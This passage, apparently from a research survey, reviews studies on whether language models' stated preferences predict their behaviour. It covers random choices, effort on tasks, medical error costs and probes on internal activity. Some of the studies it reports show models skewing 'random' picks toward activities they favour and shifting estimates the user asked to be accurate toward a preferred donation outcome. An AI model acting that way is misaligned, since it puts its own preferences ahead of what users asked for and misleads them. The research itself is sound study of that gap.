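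| Longer tasks using software tools | No significant effect |

The high correlations for advice are limited evidence that preferences predict behaviour, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The effects on reading were tiny. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. For the longer tasks, Slama and colleagues compared only ten recipients, too few to detect a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may reduce how much preferences influence their work for a user. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations picked up in training, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to drive behaviour.

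*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stated preferences can predict its choices even when it is asked to choose at random. Models rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, using five wordings of the question. In separate conversations, a user asked the same models to settle an argument between friends by picking one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5 picked the activities it had rated highly much more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between ratings and picks. When it could read a clock to get a random number, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided which activity the number stood for after seeing it. A tool that flipped a coin left less room for this, and the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

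Here the preference influenced the choice even though the user had asked the model to leave it out. The ratings may have reflected what the models thought would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of that and found that the models' own preferences usually explained the choices better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out this possibility.

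Betley and colleagues also measured effort directly. They had models try to send money to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The number of attempts correlated with the model's stated liking for the recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about fifteen recipients, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, so the result is clear only for Claude.

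These findings seem to conflict with those of Zhou and Ackerman, but a difference between the tasks might explain why. Giving advice, picking an activity and sending money all bring about an outcome directly, whereas a better essay does so only by winning a competition. Another test by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation. A user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above some threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round. Most models' estimates moved towards the side that helped the good cause. The donation was unrelated to giraffes, just as the pandas were unrelated to the essay, but the model could secure it just by choosing a number. The conflict might also be due to differences between the models tested, and giving the same models both kinds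 of task would show whether it is.

### Stated priorities and actual decisions

A ranking of outcomes is easier to state than the strength of a trade-off. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether models can report how they weigh two kinds of medical error. A false negative misses a disease that the patient has, and a false positive diagnoses one that the patient doesn't have. If a false negative is k times as bad, and p is the probability of disease, a doctor minimises the expected harm by diagnosing the disease whenever

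p > 1/(1 + k).

The threshold is 20% when k = 4 and 5% when k = 19. A model that reports k = 19 but decides as if k were 4 will contradict its statement for every patient whose probability of disease is between 5% and 20%.

Yamin and colleagues also allowed a third option, deferring the decision, which had its own cost. For each case, a model estimated the probability of disease and, separately, made a decision. The researchers found the costs that best explained the decisions and compared them with the costs the model reported. The table shows how many decisions each set of costs predicted correctly.

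| Model | Costs reported for the task in general | Costs reported for the particular case | Costs fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these decisions. Even so, when GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, its reports did worse than guessing among the three options, which would be right a third of the time. The models generally exaggerated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive.

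Revealed preferences, like stated ones, can depend on the wording of the prompt, so the models' decisions weren't a fixed standard. The models deferred less when the prompt included their own earlier estimate of the probability, and the costs implied by their decisions also changed.

Whether stated preferences predict behaviour can also depend on the situation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' one-off decisions in standard tests of preferences with their choices in strategic games. In the tests, the models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games. Experiments have found that such tests correlate with strategic behaviour in people, but that can't be assumed for models.

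The gap between stated preferences and behaviour depends partly on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* found that when models could give a neutral answer to general questions about values, their remaining answers correlated much more strongly with their choices in concrete scenarios. Letting them stay neutral in the scenarios too reduced the correlation to about zero or below, because many models then consistently answered that it depended or that the options were equal. The correlation was low in that case because there were too few choices to compare, not because the choices contradicted the stated values.

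Those scenarios are also hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, make this criticism of *Alignment Revisited*, which compared models' views on sacrificing one person to save five with what they said they would do if they controlled the trolley. Wang and colleagues instead made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often when the work was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't want to hear. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer loops, as Mazeika and colleagues found with hypothetical outcomes, but the two studies agree here only on how orderly the preferences are, not on what the models prefer. To measure hypothetical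 bias in a model, a researcher would have to offer the same tasks with and without requiring the model to do the one it chose.

### Correcting answers with behaviour

Behaviour can also help to interpret answers, which matters if people misuse rating scales without realising it, as the commenter on Armstrong's robot example suspected. Suppose someone rates losing a pen at 1 and losing a phone at 10, but would give up 100 pens to keep the phone. If each pen matters equally, the phone's true weight is 100 times the pen's. Suppose also that the person's ratings follow the rule

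rating = weightᵏ.

Then 100ᵏ = 10, so k is ½, and a coat that the person rates at 5 has a weight of 25. We can correct the whole scale from this one trade, which we could not do with any number of further ratings.

The calculation assumes that the trade is closer to the truth than the ratings and that the same k applies to everything, but neither assumption comes from the data. The commenter thought that a model of a person needs the right number of such layers between desires and answers. A model with too few can't reproduce what people do, while one with too many predicts their behaviour but contains nothing recognisable as a desire. This is the problem of goals and planners again, since a flexible enough account of someone's errors can fit any set of weights. It helps to fix the form of the correction in advance and test it on trades that weren't used to estimate it.

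### Does a mismatch refute the preference?

For Armstrong, a preference is a judgement in a mental model, so someone can have a preference and never act on it. Suppose the cinema-goer says they would like their friend to come, but always goes alone. The preference can still be real and the answer accurate. They may dislike asking for company more than they like having it, or they may forget to ask. They may also have pictured a free Saturday when they answered, while in practice they go straight from work.

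But if such excuses are always available, behaviour can never count against an answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing each excuse. The friend could offer to come, which removes the need to ask. The researcher could repeat the question about a weekday evening, or send the person a reminder. If the person still goes alone after all this, the most likely explanation is that they were being polite and the answer never described their mental model. The mismatch then counts against the assumption that people report their models accurately, at least for questions like this one.

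How much a mismatch matters also depends on what the researcher wants the utility function for. A smoker who wants to quit may reasonably want an AI to act on that wish rather than on their smoking habit. Someone trying to predict what a language model will do has no such reason to favour its answers over its actions. On Armstrong's definition, the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment might really have judged one outcome to be better, but their utility functions would still be useless for predicting the quality of an essay.

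With language models, researchers can at least look for the judgement itself. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an attempt to do this by fitting a utility function to a model's choices among 10,000 tasks and then training a probe, a simple formula that predicts those utilities from the model's internal activity. If the model likes mathematics, a probe could predict well just by recognising mathematics. The test is therefore to change the context so that the model prefers something else. The probe's predictions should follow the change if it has found an evaluation, but not if it only recognises mathematics. Such evidence would bear on Armstrong's definition more directly than answers or behaviour.
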